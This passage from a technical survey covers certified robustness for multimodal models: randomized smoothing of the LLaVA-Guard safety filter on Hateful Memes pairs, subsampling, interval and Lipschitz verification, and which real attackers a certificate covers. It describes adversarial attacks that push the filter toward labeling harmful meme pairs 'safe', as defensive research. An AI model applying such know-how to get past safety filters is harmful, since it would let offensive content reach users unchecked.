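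The test pairs come from Hateful Memes, a collection of pictures with captions that are often offensive only in combination. Delattre and colleagues dropped every caption that LLaVA-Guard classified as unsafe without its picture. They then removed the text from the pictures with an image editor and kept only pairs where the picture alone was "safe" and the pair was "unsafe", which left 400 pairs. One caption, "Look how many people love you", is harmless without its picture.

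The main results cover 100 of these pairs. Delattre and colleagues kept only pairs for which text-only or joint smoothing certified a text budget above zero. Because this selection depends on the outcome being measured, the averages don't show what to expect from all 400 pairs.

| Method | Average image radius | Average text budget |
|---|---|---|
| Image-only smoothing | 3.99 | 0 |
| Text-only smoothing | 0 | 3.26 |
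| Joint smoothing | 3.76 (at d = 1) | 3.07 |

In the last row, the radius of 3.76 is for a single added token, while 3.07 is the average of the largest text budget for each pair, so the two numbers don't form one guarantee. In a separate table with the same average of 3.07, the image radius at each pair's largest text budget averages 3.21.

Delattre and colleagues conclude that joint certification weakens the guarantee only slightly compared with certifying one channel, but their averages can't establish this for individual pairs. By the formula, allowing for one added token reduces a pair's image radius by at least 0.7σ at the same p_A. The study seems to have used a σ of 1.0, which would make the reduction at least three times the reported difference of 0.23. Joint noise probably didn't offset this by raising p_A, because the filter was slightly less accurate on noisy pairs when the noise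 was joint.

The averages probably cover different pairs. When the noise replaces every suffix token (β = 1), joint smoothing certified only 41% of pairs, yet the average text budget is 8.00, the largest that the study computed. The average can equal this maximum only if it leaves out the pairs without a certificate. At the standard β = 0.25, joint smoothing certified 71%, so the averages in the last row may omit more than a quarter of a subset already chosen for being certifiable.

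| Chance of replacing each suffix token, β | Pairs certified | Average text budget | Average image radius at that budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82% | 2.29 | 4.99 |
| 0.25 | 71% | 3.07 | 3.21 |
| 0.5 | 59% | 4.00 | 3.24 |
| 1.0 | 41% | 8.00 | 4.57 |

Certified accuracy is more informative because uncertified pairs lower it. For three added tokens and an image radius of 0.5, it was 38% with σ = 0.5 and 36% with σ = 1.0. With five or more added tokens, the certificates were nearly useless even when the image barely changed, as the formula predicts. With σ = 1.0, there were no certificates beyond three tokens.

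The method also worked without retuning on MM-SafetyBench, a broader collection of 1,680 samples. Only 7.5% of them were unsafe solely because of the combination of text and image, and on these the average text budget was 3.62 and the average image radius 3.37. Another test used census records, with numbers as the continuous channel and categories as the discrete one. Over 30% of records were certified at a radius of 1.9 when no categories were changed, but none were certified beyond 0.75 when two were changed.

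### When the attacker can edit the caption

An attacker who only adds a suffix leaves the original caption unchanged, and the defender adds no noise to it. If the attacker may replace any token, the defender has to add noise to the whole caption, and almost no guarantee remains. The average text budget was 1.02 tokens for text-only smoothing and 0.33 for joint smoothing.

One reason is that the noise removes evidence LLaVA-Guard needs. With β = 0.25 and σ = 1.0, its accuracy on noisy pairs was 91% when only the suffix of the text was noisy, but 33% when the whole text was. A certificate for one token requires LLaVA-Guard to flag more than 75% of the noisy copies.

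The other reason for a small text budget is that changing the text may change the correct label, as it can with short text prompts. Delattre and colleagues point out that replacing "love" with "hate" in the caption above can reverse the decision. When a meme depends on a single word, the task itself partly limits the text budget.

### How much of the image radius comes from the threshold

Delattre and colleagues took their threshold τ, about one flagged copy in 21,700, from Chen and colleagues' calibration on text. Its effect on image radii is easy to isolate, because the image-only radius is

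σ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(τ)),

and −Φ⁻¹(4.6 × 10⁻⁵) is 3.91. Under a majority vote this second term is zero. The low threshold therefore adds 3.91σ to the radius of every input, however the filter performs. The table shows what this means at σ = 1.0.

| Copies flagged, p_A | Radius under majority vote | Radius at τ = 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 1.58 |
| 53% | 0.08 | 3.99 |
| 90% | 1.28 | 5.19 |
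| 99% | 2.33 | 6.24 |

The study's main table doesn't state σ, but σ = 0.5 is impossible, because even a filter that flags all 10,000 copies would get an image-only radius of 3.61, below the reported average of 3.99. The text budget of 3.07 also matches the β = 0.25 row in the comparison of noise levels, which used σ = 1.0. If σ was 1.0, the threshold accounts for 3.91 of the 3.99 average. A pair with a radius of exactly 3.99 has a p_A of about 53%, and a majority vote would give it a radius of 0.08. The average under a majority vote would be somewhat higher than 0.08, since pairs with p_A below one half would count as zero instead of as negative values.

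Joint certificates depend on τ even more. With β = 0.25, V cannot exceed 0.25 once the attacker changes a token, so under a majority vote the method would not certify any text change.

Sun et al. (2025) argue in *Average Certified Radius Is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that researchers should stop using average radii and report the distribution of p_A instead. That would help here because readers could then calculate the radii for any threshold they consider acceptable.

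A low threshold is legitimate for a filter that should err on the side of blocking, but the size of the radius then has to be weighed against the number of harmless pairs the filter blocks. Delattre and colleagues report no false-alarm rate on safe pairs. They did check that Gaussian noise alone doesn't make the filter answer "unsafe", which is reassuring, but that check doesn't measure the false-alarm rate at a threshold of one copy in 21,700. The calibration by Chen and colleagues can't substitute for that measurement, because it involved other filters and no images.

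Measuring the rate would take more noisy copies than the study used. If none of 10,000 copies of a safe pair is flagged, the 99% upper bound on the share flagged is 4.6 × 10⁻⁴, ten times τ. Suitable test pairs would be easy to make by giving each caption a harmless picture, or each picture a harmless caption, much as Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues built their matched pairs. Testing these pairs would also show whether the smoothed filter still depends on the combination of caption and picture. The unsmoothed filter classified each caption and picture as safe alone, but the smoothed one might flag some of them at such a low threshold.

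### Attacking the smoothed filter

Delattre and colleagues also attacked the smoothed filter on 20 pairs. Their attack alternates between improving the suffix and the image, and directly raises the share of noisy copies labeled "safe".

| Attack budget | Copies labeled "safe" |
|---|---|
| Certified text and image budgets | 74.3% |
| Image budget tripled | 76.6% |
| Two more tokens | 76.4% |
| Four more tokens | 90.2% |

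To break the certificate, the attack would have to raise the share above 99.995%, and none of these results comes close. Under a majority vote, the same attacks would have succeeded on average while staying within the certified budgets. The starting share isn't reported, so we can't tell how much of the 74.3% is due to the attack.

Tripling the image budget gained the attacker about two points, while allowing four more tokens gained sixteen, which suggests text is the more exposed channel. A stronger attack might give a different result, since this one searched for only 20 steps. It also estimated its progress from 1,000 copies, far too few to distinguish a share of one in 21,700 from zero.

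### The cost of a joint certificate

On an H100 GPU, image-only certification with 10,000 copies took about 156 seconds per input. Joint certification took about 500 seconds, because it covers several text budgets instead of one. Running LLaVA-Guard takes almost all of this time, and the bisections add less than a second. Faster attention code cut the time by about 30% without changing the certificate.

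A faster version that covers up to eight tokens in one pass took 44 seconds, but it lowered the average image radius from 2.07 to 1.55 and the average text budget from 1.48 to 1.23.

The filter is also slow, because such a low threshold requires about 100,000 copies per decision. At the speed of image-only certification, each pair a user submits would take 26 minutes.

### Subsampling both inputs

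*MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) keeps a small random selection of elements from each input, such as video frames and audio samples, and discards the rest instead of adding noise. The model classifies many such selections, and a majority vote determines the final prediction. The attacker may change a limited number of elements in each input by any amount.

The proof uses the chance κ that a selection contains none of the changed elements. If input i has n_i elements, of which the method keeps k_i and the attacker changes r_i, then κ is the product over the inputs of

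C(n_i − r_i, k_i) / C(n_i, k_i),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k elements out of n. The attack can only affect the remaining share, 1 − κ. It can at most remove that much from the winning class and add that much to the runner-up, so the decision is safe if the winner leads by at least 2(1 − κ).

Wang and colleagues tested MMCert on RAVDESS, a set of recordings of people expressing emotions, where each input has 108 video frames and 79,380 audio samples. MMCert kept five frames and 1,000 audio samples. When the attacker could change eight elements in each input, it guaranteed correct answers on more than 40% of recordings, while the comparison method, randomized ablation, guaranteed none. Randomized ablation selects from a single pool of all elements, so on average it keeps the same fraction of video and audio, whereas MMCert lets the user set each fraction separately.

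The certified accuracy fell to zero at ten changed elements per input, probably because of the small number of selections rather than a weakness of the model. With ten changes, κ is 0.54, so the winner needs a lead of 0.93. Wang and colleagues drew 100 selections per recording at α = 0.001, and even if all 100 agree, the provable lead is at most 0.87. The method still certified more than 40% when the attacker could only add elements, and more than 60% when the attacker could only delete them.

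MMCert also beat randomized ablation in every setting on a second task, finding the road in a colour image and a matching depth image. Wang and colleagues advise keeping fewer elements from whichever input the attacker can change more, as long as accuracy without an attack doesn't suffer.

### Comparing subsampling with joint noise

Delattre and colleagues applied this kind of subsampling to LLaVA-Guard on about 100 of their meme pairs. They treated tokens and image patches as the elements and drew 10,000 selections per pair.

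| Share of each input kept | Pairs with p_A above the threshold | Average p_A |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 of 100 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0 of 100 | 0.120 |
| 20% | 0 of 100 | 0.056 |
| 10% | 0 of 100 | 0.033 |
| 5% | 0 of 100 | 0.018 |

These figures can't have been computed with the joint method's threshold. A count of zero at that threshold would mean that no pair had a p_A above 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, so the average couldn't be 0.12. The threshold for subsampling was presumably one half, as in an ordinary majority vote. At that threshold, the joint method wouldn't certify any text changes either, so the count of zero doesn't show that one method is better than the other.

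The low values of p_A are stronger evidence. A selection that keeps half of the tokens contains any particular token half the time, so p_A has to be above 0.5 to certify even one changed token, whatever the threshold. If the count in the table used a threshold of one half, no pair met this condition. When selections keep a smaller fraction of the tokens, the average p_A is again below that fraction, although individual pairs could be above it.

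LLaVA-Guard was also at a disadvantage because nobody had trained it on incomplete inputs. Wang and colleagues trained their models on selections of up to 5% of the elements, and they say accuracy is low without this step. The joint method, by contrast, had a denoiser to help with the image noise.

Training might raise p_A, but it can't help when a decision depends on one word. If the method keeps a share ρ of the tokens, that word is missing from a share 1 − ρ of the selections, and the filter can't flag those. So p_A is at most ρ, but the certificate for one changed token requires p_A to exceed ρ. The certificate should fail here, because an attacker who can replace any token would replace that one. Delattre and colleagues attribute the failure to subsampling, which removes the link between words and picture that noise preserves. Their explanation fits the images, but for the text the difference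 in threat models matters at least as much. Their better results assume that the attacker only adds a suffix, and when the attacker could edit the caption, their own method's budget fell to a third of a token.

Subsampling works well when evidence is repeated across the input. A face that looks angry in one frame usually looks angry in most of the others, so five frames out of 108 are often enough to recognize the emotion, and replacing eight of the 108 changes little. The same would hold for a long recording in which a speaker repeats a request, or for a video that shows a weapon throughout. Subsampling also covers attacks that replace whole frames, which are far too large for a Gaussian certificate. It doesn't protect against a faint change to every pixel, because every sample would then contain altered elements.

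## Interval bounds and Lipschitz bounds

Interval bound propagation most directly handles attacks that change every pixel slightly. An ℓ∞ budget gives each input value a lower and an upper limit, and the method carries these limits through the network, layer by layer, to get limits for the output. If the lower limit of a filter's "unsafe" score is above the threshold, no allowed change can flip the decision. A Lipschitz bound instead uses a single number, the most the output can change per unit of change in the input.

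Interval bounds and Lipschitz bounds are both computed from the network's weights. The theorems showing that smoothing's ℓ∞ radius shrinks with √D don't apply to them, because those theorems assume the defender knows only p_A. The certificate is deterministic and covers the model itself instead of a vote over noisy copies of the input. But the proof has to account for every operation in the model, and any slack in one layer's bound carries over to the next.

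### From two pixels to a score

For a linear layer with weights W and bias b, let the vectors μ and r hold the midpoints and half-widths of the input intervals. The output intervals then have midpoints Wμ + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| is W with each entry replaced by its absolute value. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives these formulas, which come from Gowal and colleagues. A ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Its output never falls when its input rises, so applying it to the lower and upper limits of an interval gives the limits of the output.

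Suppose a picture has two pixels, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.2, and an attacker may change each by up to 0.1. The first layer computes x₁ − x₂ and x₁ − 3x₂, and each result goes through a ReLU. The score is the first ReLU output minus the second.

- After the linear layer, x₁ − x₂ is between 0.1 and 0.5, and x₁ − 3x₂ is between −0.5 and 0.3.
- After the ReLUs, the limits are 0.1 and 0.5 for the first value and 0 and 0.3 for the second.
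- The score is therefore between 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2 and 0.5 − 0 = 0.5.

The true range of the score is 0.1 to 0.4, so the decision is safe if the threshold is zero. Interval bounds can't prove this because their lower limit is −0.2. That limit combines a first value of 0.1, which requires x₂ = 0.3, with a second value of 0.3, which requires x₂ = 0.1. No picture can have both, but interval bounds are calculated without accounting for the fact that the two values come from the same pixels.

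### How the slack grows with depth

The same error occurs thousands of times in a wide network. If linear layers have 1,024 inputs and outputs, random weights of variance 1/1,024 keep typical values at the same size from layer to layer. The average weight has magnitude 0.025, so each output's half-width is 1,024 × 0.025, or about 25 times the input's. This bound is exact for one layer, because an attacker can choose the sign of every input change to push one particular output to its limit.

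Several such layers in a row are equivalent to a single linear layer whose weights also have variance 1/1,024, so the exact half-width is about 25 times the input's at any depth. The half-width computed with intervals grows by a factor of 25 at every layer, because it is calculated as if the attacker could choose the worst signs separately at each one.

| Layers | Exact half-width, relative to the input's | Interval half-width | Excess |
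|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5 | 25.5 | none |
| 2 | 25.5 | 650 | 25 times |
| 3 | 25.5 | 16,600 | 650 times |
| 10 | 25.5 | 10¹⁴ | 5 × 10¹² times |

ReLUs between the layers slow the intervals' growth only a little. A ReLU cuts off about half of an interval centred near zero, so with the same weights the intervals still grow about 13-fold per layer.

Networks can do much better if their training penalises wide intervals. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, all recent leading methods for training certifiable networks are based on interval propagation. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list results for several small convolutional networks trained this way. On CIFAR-10, one classifies 83.5% of unaltered pictures correctly and has a certified accuracy of 66.0% at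 an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. For another network, at a radius of 8/255, the figures are 57.2% and 35.5%. A verifier with tighter bounds than plain interval propagation produced these certificates.

A deterministic certificate therefore exists at the common attack budget of 8/255, but it is for small images in ten classes, and the network trained to achieve it misclassifies 43% of unaltered images. A pretrained multimodal model was not trained this way, so its intervals would behave more like those of the random layers.

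### What attention adds

An attention head in a transformer computes a score for each token by taking the dot product of a query vector and the token's key vector. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average of the tokens' value vectors. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) gives the exact limits of each weight when every score can vary within its own interval. A weight is largest when its own score is at its upper limit and all the others are at their lower limits.

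Consider the 576 visual tokens of LLaVA-1.5 with equal scores, so that each has a weight of 1/576, or 0.0017. If every score may move by 5 in either direction, the largest possible weight is

1 / (1 + 575 × e⁻¹⁰) = 0.97,

and the smallest is about 0.00000008. As far as the intervals can tell, the head may ignore any given patch or attend to almost nothing else. If the scores could move by only 0.5, each weight would stay between 0.0006 and 0.0047.

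The next step, averaging the values using these weights, can make this much worse. If the values are between −1 and 1, their weighted average is too. But a verifier that multiplies each weight's interval by each value's interval and adds the results gets an upper bound of 576 × 0.97, or about 560. To avoid this, it has to use the fact that the weights add up to 1.

Ataei measured how quickly attention weights become uncertain in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model. When each token vector a head reads can move by up to 1% of its length, the least certain weight in a typical head has an upper bound about 14 times its lower bound. At 2%, the ratio is about 190.

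Ataei also proves that when the scores have intervals and the values are fixed, sorting the values is enough to find the exact worst case for the softmax. The difficulty comes from multiplying a query by a key when both can change. Finding the worst case is NP-hard even for two tokens whose coordinates vary within intervals. Once a score can move over a range between 1.12 and 2, no efficient algorithm can come within 1/200 of the output's range on every such head, unless P = NP. These are worst-case results, so trained heads may be easier.

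The problem becomes tractable when the query is fixed, and solving it exactly for a typical GPT-2 head then took 0.13 seconds. In LLaVA, this would apply to the language model's first layer, where the question tokens' vectors do not yet depend on the picture. By the second layer, those vectors contain information from the visual tokens, so the question tokens' queries vary too.

### Keeping track of where a value came from

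Tighter methods keep some record of how each value depends on the input. CROWN, introduced by Zhang and colleagues in 2018, bounds each ReLU between two straight lines and then works backwards from the output to get a bound that is linear in the pixels. In the two-pixel example, let h stand for x₁ − 3x₂, which lies between −0.5 and 0.3. On that range, ReLU(h) is never above the line 0.375(h + 0.5). Substituting this line for the ReLU gives

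score ≥ (x₁ − x₂) − 0.375(x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.5) = 0.625x₁ + 0.125x₂ − 0.1875.

The smallest value of the right-hand side is 0.075, at x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.1. This is positive, so the method proves the decision safe where interval bounds could not.

The line below the ReLU can be αh for any slope α from 0 to 1. Choosing α = 0 gives an upper bound of 0.5 on the score, and α = 1/3 lowers the bound to 0.4, which is the true maximum. The "α" in α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition, refers to tuning these slopes by gradient ascent.

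The "β" refers to how the verifier handles branching, which means splitting a problem into cases. If h is negative, the score is x₁ − x₂, which is at least 0.1. If h is positive, the score is 2x₂, which is at least 0.2. Together, the two cases prove that the minimum is exactly 0.1. Each further ReLU that needs splitting can double the number of cases.

A zonotope records the same kind of dependence in another form. *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (2021) defines it as a centre plus a matrix times a list of error terms, each between −1 and 1. In the example, the pixels become 0.5 + 0.1ν₁ and 0.2 + 0.1ν₂. Later values share ν₁ and ν₂, so changes that cancel in the network also cancel in the bound. Each uncertain ReLU adds a new error term. The zonotope bounds the example's score between 0.075 and 0.4125.

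This record-keeping takes a lot of memory and computation. In the seven-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, the visual tokens contain 576 × 4,096 numbers, or about 2.4 million. Interval bounds need two limits for each number, while CROWN needs two linear functions of 338,688 pixel values. That is about 1.6 trillion coefficients for one layer, or 3.2 terabytes at two bytes per coefficient. A verifier can compute them in batches to save memory, but it still has to do all the arithmetic and repeat it for the next layer.

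Branching adds to this even for small networks. Ladner and colleagues report a test in which α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 properties of small convolutional networks. It timed out on 5% of the properties overall and on 14% for one of the wider networks.

### Limits of intervals and linear bounds

In theory, intervals can be good enough for any task. Neural networks can approximate any continuous function, a property called universal approximation. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes results that extend this property to networks that intervals can verify, but the networks these results construct are likely to be exponentially large.

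In 2021, Mirman, Baader and Vechev proved that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a valid robustness requirement on those points that interval analysis cannot prove. This doesn't contradict the positive result that, for any given requirement, one can build a network that interval analysis verifies. The negative result is stronger for networks with one hidden layer. For any radius below 1, there is a set of points, 2 apart, that no such network can classify in a way that interval analysis proves robust at that radius.

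Linear bounds such as CROWN's have a different limit, which comes from relaxing one neuron at a time. In 2019, Salman and colleagues put the existing methods of this kind into a common framework and computed the best bound it allows, which took more than 22 years of processor time. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, this optimal bound closed little of the gap between what verifiers could prove and what attacks could break. Branching avoids this limit, as do methods that bound several neurons together.

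Ataei finds a similar barrier for transformers. Layer normalization rescales each token's vector by dividing by the spread of its numbers. In GPT-2 small, each vector has 768 numbers, and computing their spread requires the average of their squares. If an attacker can move the whole vector by a distance of up to ρ, the squared changes add up to at most ρ². A method that bounds each square separately has to assume that every number could change by the full ρ, which makes this part of the bound 767 times too large. Choosing better slopes cannot reduce this excess for a single layer of operations.

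Ataei's own method bounds all parts of one attention head together. Its bounds were tighter than those of CROWN and α-CROWN on every head of GPT-2 small, typically by a factor of four to twenty. But computing one bound took a median of 22 seconds for a head reading five tokens and 382 seconds for a head reading thirteen, and an image in LLaVA has 576 tokens. Each bound also covers only one head's output in one direction, not the model's next word. A weaker version, whose size grows linearly with the number of tokens, keeps the same theoretical accuracy guarantee, but Ataei did not measure how much precision it loses.

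### Why lists of synonyms were easier

Researchers got useful interval certificates for text early on by restricting the attacker to a list of similar words for each position. A 100-word review with five options per word has 5¹⁰⁰ variants, too many to test. In 2019, Jia and colleagues instead computed the smallest box around the vectors of each word's options and passed the 100 boxes through the network together, which covers every combination in one pass.

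Sentiment classifiers for film reviews trained with these intervals stayed correct on 75% of reviews under adversarial word substitutions, compared with 8% after ordinary training and 35% after training on randomly altered reviews. The networks were small and shallow, so the intervals had few layers to grow through. Training could also shrink the input boxes by moving word vectors closer together, which it can't do with pixels.

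Ataei's results add a second reason. When each token has an explicit list of candidates, the exact worst case for one attention head is easy to compute, even if the query varies, because once a candidate for the query is fixed, the remaining choices can be made almost independently. But this advantage lasts for only one layer. After that, each token's vector depends on the choices at every position, so the list of possible vectors is as long as the list of possible texts.

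A benchmark in the 2026 competition, safeNLP, extends the idea from words to whole sentences, using questions to a chatbot such as requests for medical advice. For each question, an existing sentence encoder converts generated rephrasings to lists of 30 numbers, and a box encloses these lists. A verifier must prove that a classifier with 128 hidden units gives the same label everywhere in the box. The two best verifiers settled all 1,080 cases, proving 418 and finding counterexamples in 662.

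These proofs start after the sentence encoder, much as a feature-level certificate for images stops before the language model. The encoder may place a new rephrasing outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply, and a counterexample inside the box may not correspond to any sentence.

### The transformers that verifiers have handled

Shi and colleagues published an early verifier for transformers in 2020 and tested it on text classifiers with up to three layers, allowing changes to the vectors of one or two words. In 2021, Bonaert and colleagues published DeepT, which used zonotopes adapted to ℓ1 and ℓ2 changes, handled up to twelve layers, and certified average radii up to 28 times as large as those from earlier methods. It also covered synonym substitutions throughout long sentences. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) continues this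 work by searching for the largest radius at which a given transformer is provably robust.

In the 2026 competition, each team chose among cloud machines of equal cost, and every property had a time limit. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on four of the competition's benchmarks.

| Network | Parameters | Input values that vary | Properties | Proved | Counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
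| Two vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Two residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Image generators, some with transformers | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 21 | 8 | 12 |

Parameter count alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The image generators are far larger than the vision transformers, but only five of their inputs can change. VGG-16 is a convolutional network without attention, and its properties cover changes to anything from a single pixel to the whole image.

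The vision transformers are the closest of these to the image encoder of a multimodal model, but they are tiny. One has two layers and divides a picture into four patches, and the other has three layers and uses sixteen patches. The seven-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 is about 90,000 times as large. Their designers replaced layer normalization in the vision transformers with a simpler operation to make verification easier. The models classify only about 60% of unaltered pictures correctly, and the attacker may change each pixel value by at most 1/255.

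The benchmark's designers had removed pictures that an attack could break or that a simple verifier could prove robust. Only the hard cases were left, so the 123 proofs don't amount to a certified accuracy of 61.5%.

Another verifier, ACT, reported all 200 as proved. Since the benchmark contains almost no images with known adversarial examples, a faulty verifier that always answered "robust" would get the same score. The organisers penalised ten of ACT's answers on other benchmarks, so its result here needs confirmation. They also penalised one of α,β-CROWN's answers, on a benchmark designed with hidden counterexamples. A deterministic certificate has no sampling error, but it depends on the verifier's software being correct.

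Rounding errors can also invalidate a proof. In 230 of 60,154 cases in a preliminary run of Ataei's method on artificial heads, the solver's supposed upper bound was lower than an output that some input produces. Ataei added a correction that makes the bound valid even when the solver stops at an inexact solution.

### A radius from the steepest slope

Lipschitz bounds avoid tracking individual values. Suppose no score can change by more than L per unit of ℓ2 change in the picture, and the winning score leads the runner-up by Δ. A change of length r lowers the winner by at most Lr and raises the runner-up by at most Lr, so the certified radius is

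R = Δ / (2L).

With a lead Δ of 1.2 and L = 1, the radius is 0.6. A single run of the model gives Δ, and L is the same for every picture, so computing a certificate takes no longer than producing an ordinary answer.

The usual way to bound L is to multiply the constants of the layers. A ReLU has a constant of 1, and a linear layer's constant is the most it can stretch any vector. The random 1,024-wide layers each have a constant of about 2, so the product is about 8 for three layers and 1,024 for ten. According to random-matrix theory, the true values of L are about 3.1 and 5.3. The product also overestimates, because the direction one layer stretches most is rarely the direction the next layer stretches most. At three layers it is only 2.6 times too large, while the intervals were 650 times too wide.

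An ℓ2 constant is less useful against an ℓ∞ attack. On a 224 by 224 picture, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows a change with an ℓ2 length of up to 12.2, so a network with L = 1 would need a lead of more than 24 to cover it.

Engineers can build networks for which the product is exact or nearly exact. If every layer preserves the length of vectors, as a rotation does, each constant is 1. The network certified on 69.9% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.14 works this way. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) reviews ten years of such designs. A few methods extend the idea to text. For example, Abad Rocamora and colleagues bound how much a small text classifier's output can change per inserted, deleted or replaced character. They certified 39% of the articles in a news collection against one edit and 14% against two.

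*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) presents the largest of these networks so far, with one to two billion parameters, trained on ImageNet. At a radius of 1, certified accuracy rose by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz networks. The models mix information between neighbouring parts of a picture by shifting values from one position to another, which leaves the length of the vector of values unchanged. They use neither convolutions nor attention.

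Size is therefore no longer the obstacle for Lipschitz classifiers. A multimodal model could use such a network as its image encoder, and a change of length r in the image would move the features by at most r. But certifying the model's output would still require a bound on the language model, which is a transformer.

### Attention has no global constant

In 2021, Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. For example, suppose each token is a single number that serves as its own query, key and value, and the three tokens are 0, R and −R. The first token's query is 0, so all three scores are 0 and the output is the plain average, also 0. If the first token moves slightly, its attention weights shift toward R or −R, and the output changes (1 + 2R²)/3 times as fast as the token. This factor is 67 for R =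 10 and about 6,700 for R = 100, and it grows without limit as R increases.

In a real model, layer normalization bounds the inputs to attention, so a finite Lipschitz constant exists. But layer normalization itself has a steep slope when a vector's numbers are nearly equal. GPT-2 adds 0.00001 to the variance before taking the square root and dividing, so the slope can reach 1/√0.00001, or about 316, times the layer's learned scale. Residual connections multiply the bound further. If a layer has constant 1, adding its output to its input gives a constant of up to 2. The language model in the smaller LLaVA-1.5 has 64 of these additions, which allows a factor of 2⁶⁴, or about 10¹⁹.

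*Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) lists remedies researchers have tried. Kim and colleagues replaced the product of query and key with the distance between them, so that tokens far apart, like R and −R, get almost no weight. Others changed the normalization, or took a weighted average of a layer's input and output instead of a sum, which keeps the Lipschitz constant at 1.

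These changes reduce what the model can learn. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse and Hess, 2025) describes language models trained with the Lipschitz constant held below a set limit throughout. A model with 145 million parameters and a constant below 10 predicted the next token of internet text correctly 21% of the time. A standard model of the same type reached 39.4%, and Newhouse and Hess had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴ to match that accuracy.

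With a Lipschitz bound of 10²⁶⁴, a lead of 10 between the best two tokens would give a certified radius of 5 × 10⁻²⁶⁴, which is too small to be useful. The bound multiplies the worst case of every layer, so the model is surely far less sensitive in practice. With a Lipschitz constant of 10, a lead of 2 would give a radius of 0.1 in the norm that the bound uses, which might be worth having if the model were good enough to use.

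Smoothing can also supply a Lipschitz constant, as in Pautov and colleagues' bound on averaged features. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) uses such a constant to bound classification scores, but this again requires noisy copies and introduces sampling error.

### Adding a second encoder

Models that accept both images and sound often have an encoder for each. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *SAGG*, derive a certified radius for classifiers that add up the contributions of several independent encoders. Let L₁ and L₂ be the most that a score can change per unit of change in the image and in the sound, including the weights of the final linear layer. If the attacker changes both by a length of r, each score moves by at most (L₁ + L₂)r, so the radius is

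R = Δ / (2(L₁ + L₂)).

For the same lead Δ, adding a second encoder with the same Lipschitz constant halves the radius, and using M equal encoders divides it by M. Zhang and Zhang give a slightly smaller radius, Δ / (2√(2(L₁² + L₂²))), because they first let the attacker divide a total budget between the inputs and then consider the case of equal changes. The two formulas agree when the constants are equal.

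But a second encoder usually changes the lead as well. Suppose the image contributes a lead of 2 with a constant of 1, and the sound adds a lead of 1 for the same answer with a constant of 2. The image alone would have a radius of 1, and the sound alone 0.25. Together they have a lead of at least 3 and a radius of 0.5. If the attacker can change only the image, the radius rises to 1.5, because the sound still adds to the lead and the attacker can't alter it. A fragile encoder therefore lowers the joint guarantee only if the attacker can change its input.

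Zhang and Zhang's method trains a classifier while skipping examples that appear corrupted. On a collection of short videos with sound, it lowered the estimated Lipschitz constants of both encoders compared with ordinary training, from 8.74 to 4.83 for sound and from 6.31 to 4.26 for images. The average radius rose from 0.073 to 0.185. The theorem needs an upper bound on the slope, but these radii rest on slopes measured at sample inputs. The slope may be steeper elsewhere, so the radii are not certificates.

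The formula also assumes that each encoder adds a separate term to a sum. But a language model that reads both inputs multiplies queries from one by keys from the other, so a change in the audio can alter how strongly the output responds to the image.

### Continuity on average

Knowledge Continuity, which Sun, Ma and colleagues proposed in 2024, measures how much a model's loss changes relative to the distance between two inputs in one of the model's internal layers, averaged over the data. Since every input has an internal vector, the definition needs no pixel norms or token counts and applies to both images and text.

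The resulting guarantee limits the probability that a random input whose internal vector is close to a given one has a very different loss. An attacker can still search for the rare inputs that the guarantee leaves out. Translating closeness inside the model into a number of pixels or words also requires a bound on the earlier layers. Knowledge Continuity may therefore help to find fragile layers or train more robust models, but it doesn't certify a filter's decision on a particular image.

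### No certificate from pixels to answer

None of these interval, relaxation or Lipschitz methods has certified a complete multimodal language model. The competition included a benchmark called smart_turn_multimodal, with one network and 50 properties, but the two verifiers that solved it found counterexamples to all 50, so it produced no certificates. Duong, Le and Nguyen introduced ZonoGPT for large GPT models in September 2026, but a proof for a text model would still have to be combined with a proof for an image encoder.

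For a safety filter that answers with one word, such a proof would need to bound only the difference between the scores of "safe" and "unsafe". For a chatbot that always picks the most likely token, the defender could certify the exact wording by proving that every token in the answer stays the most likely at its step under every allowed change to the picture. The radius for the answer is the smallest radius of any of its tokens, so a single close choice between two synonyms could make it almost zero.

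## Which attacks a certified ball covers

A certificate protects a ball around one input, so it helps only against attackers who have to stay inside that ball. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) examined whether real attackers face this limit. They found that more than fifty papers on defences used the same rules. The attacker receives a random clean input and may change it only slightly, as measured by a norm. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues compared these rules with attacks on real products and sorted attackers by which inputs they are free to submit.

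| What the attacker may submit | Example | Clean input to start from |
|---|---|---|
| A change nobody can notice | No convincing one found | Yes |
| Any change that preserves the content | Illegal streams of a pay-per-view boxing match | Yes |
| Anything that looks normal | A disguise that gets past both guards and face recognition | No |
| Anything that carries a certain message or function | Spam in the form of images | No |
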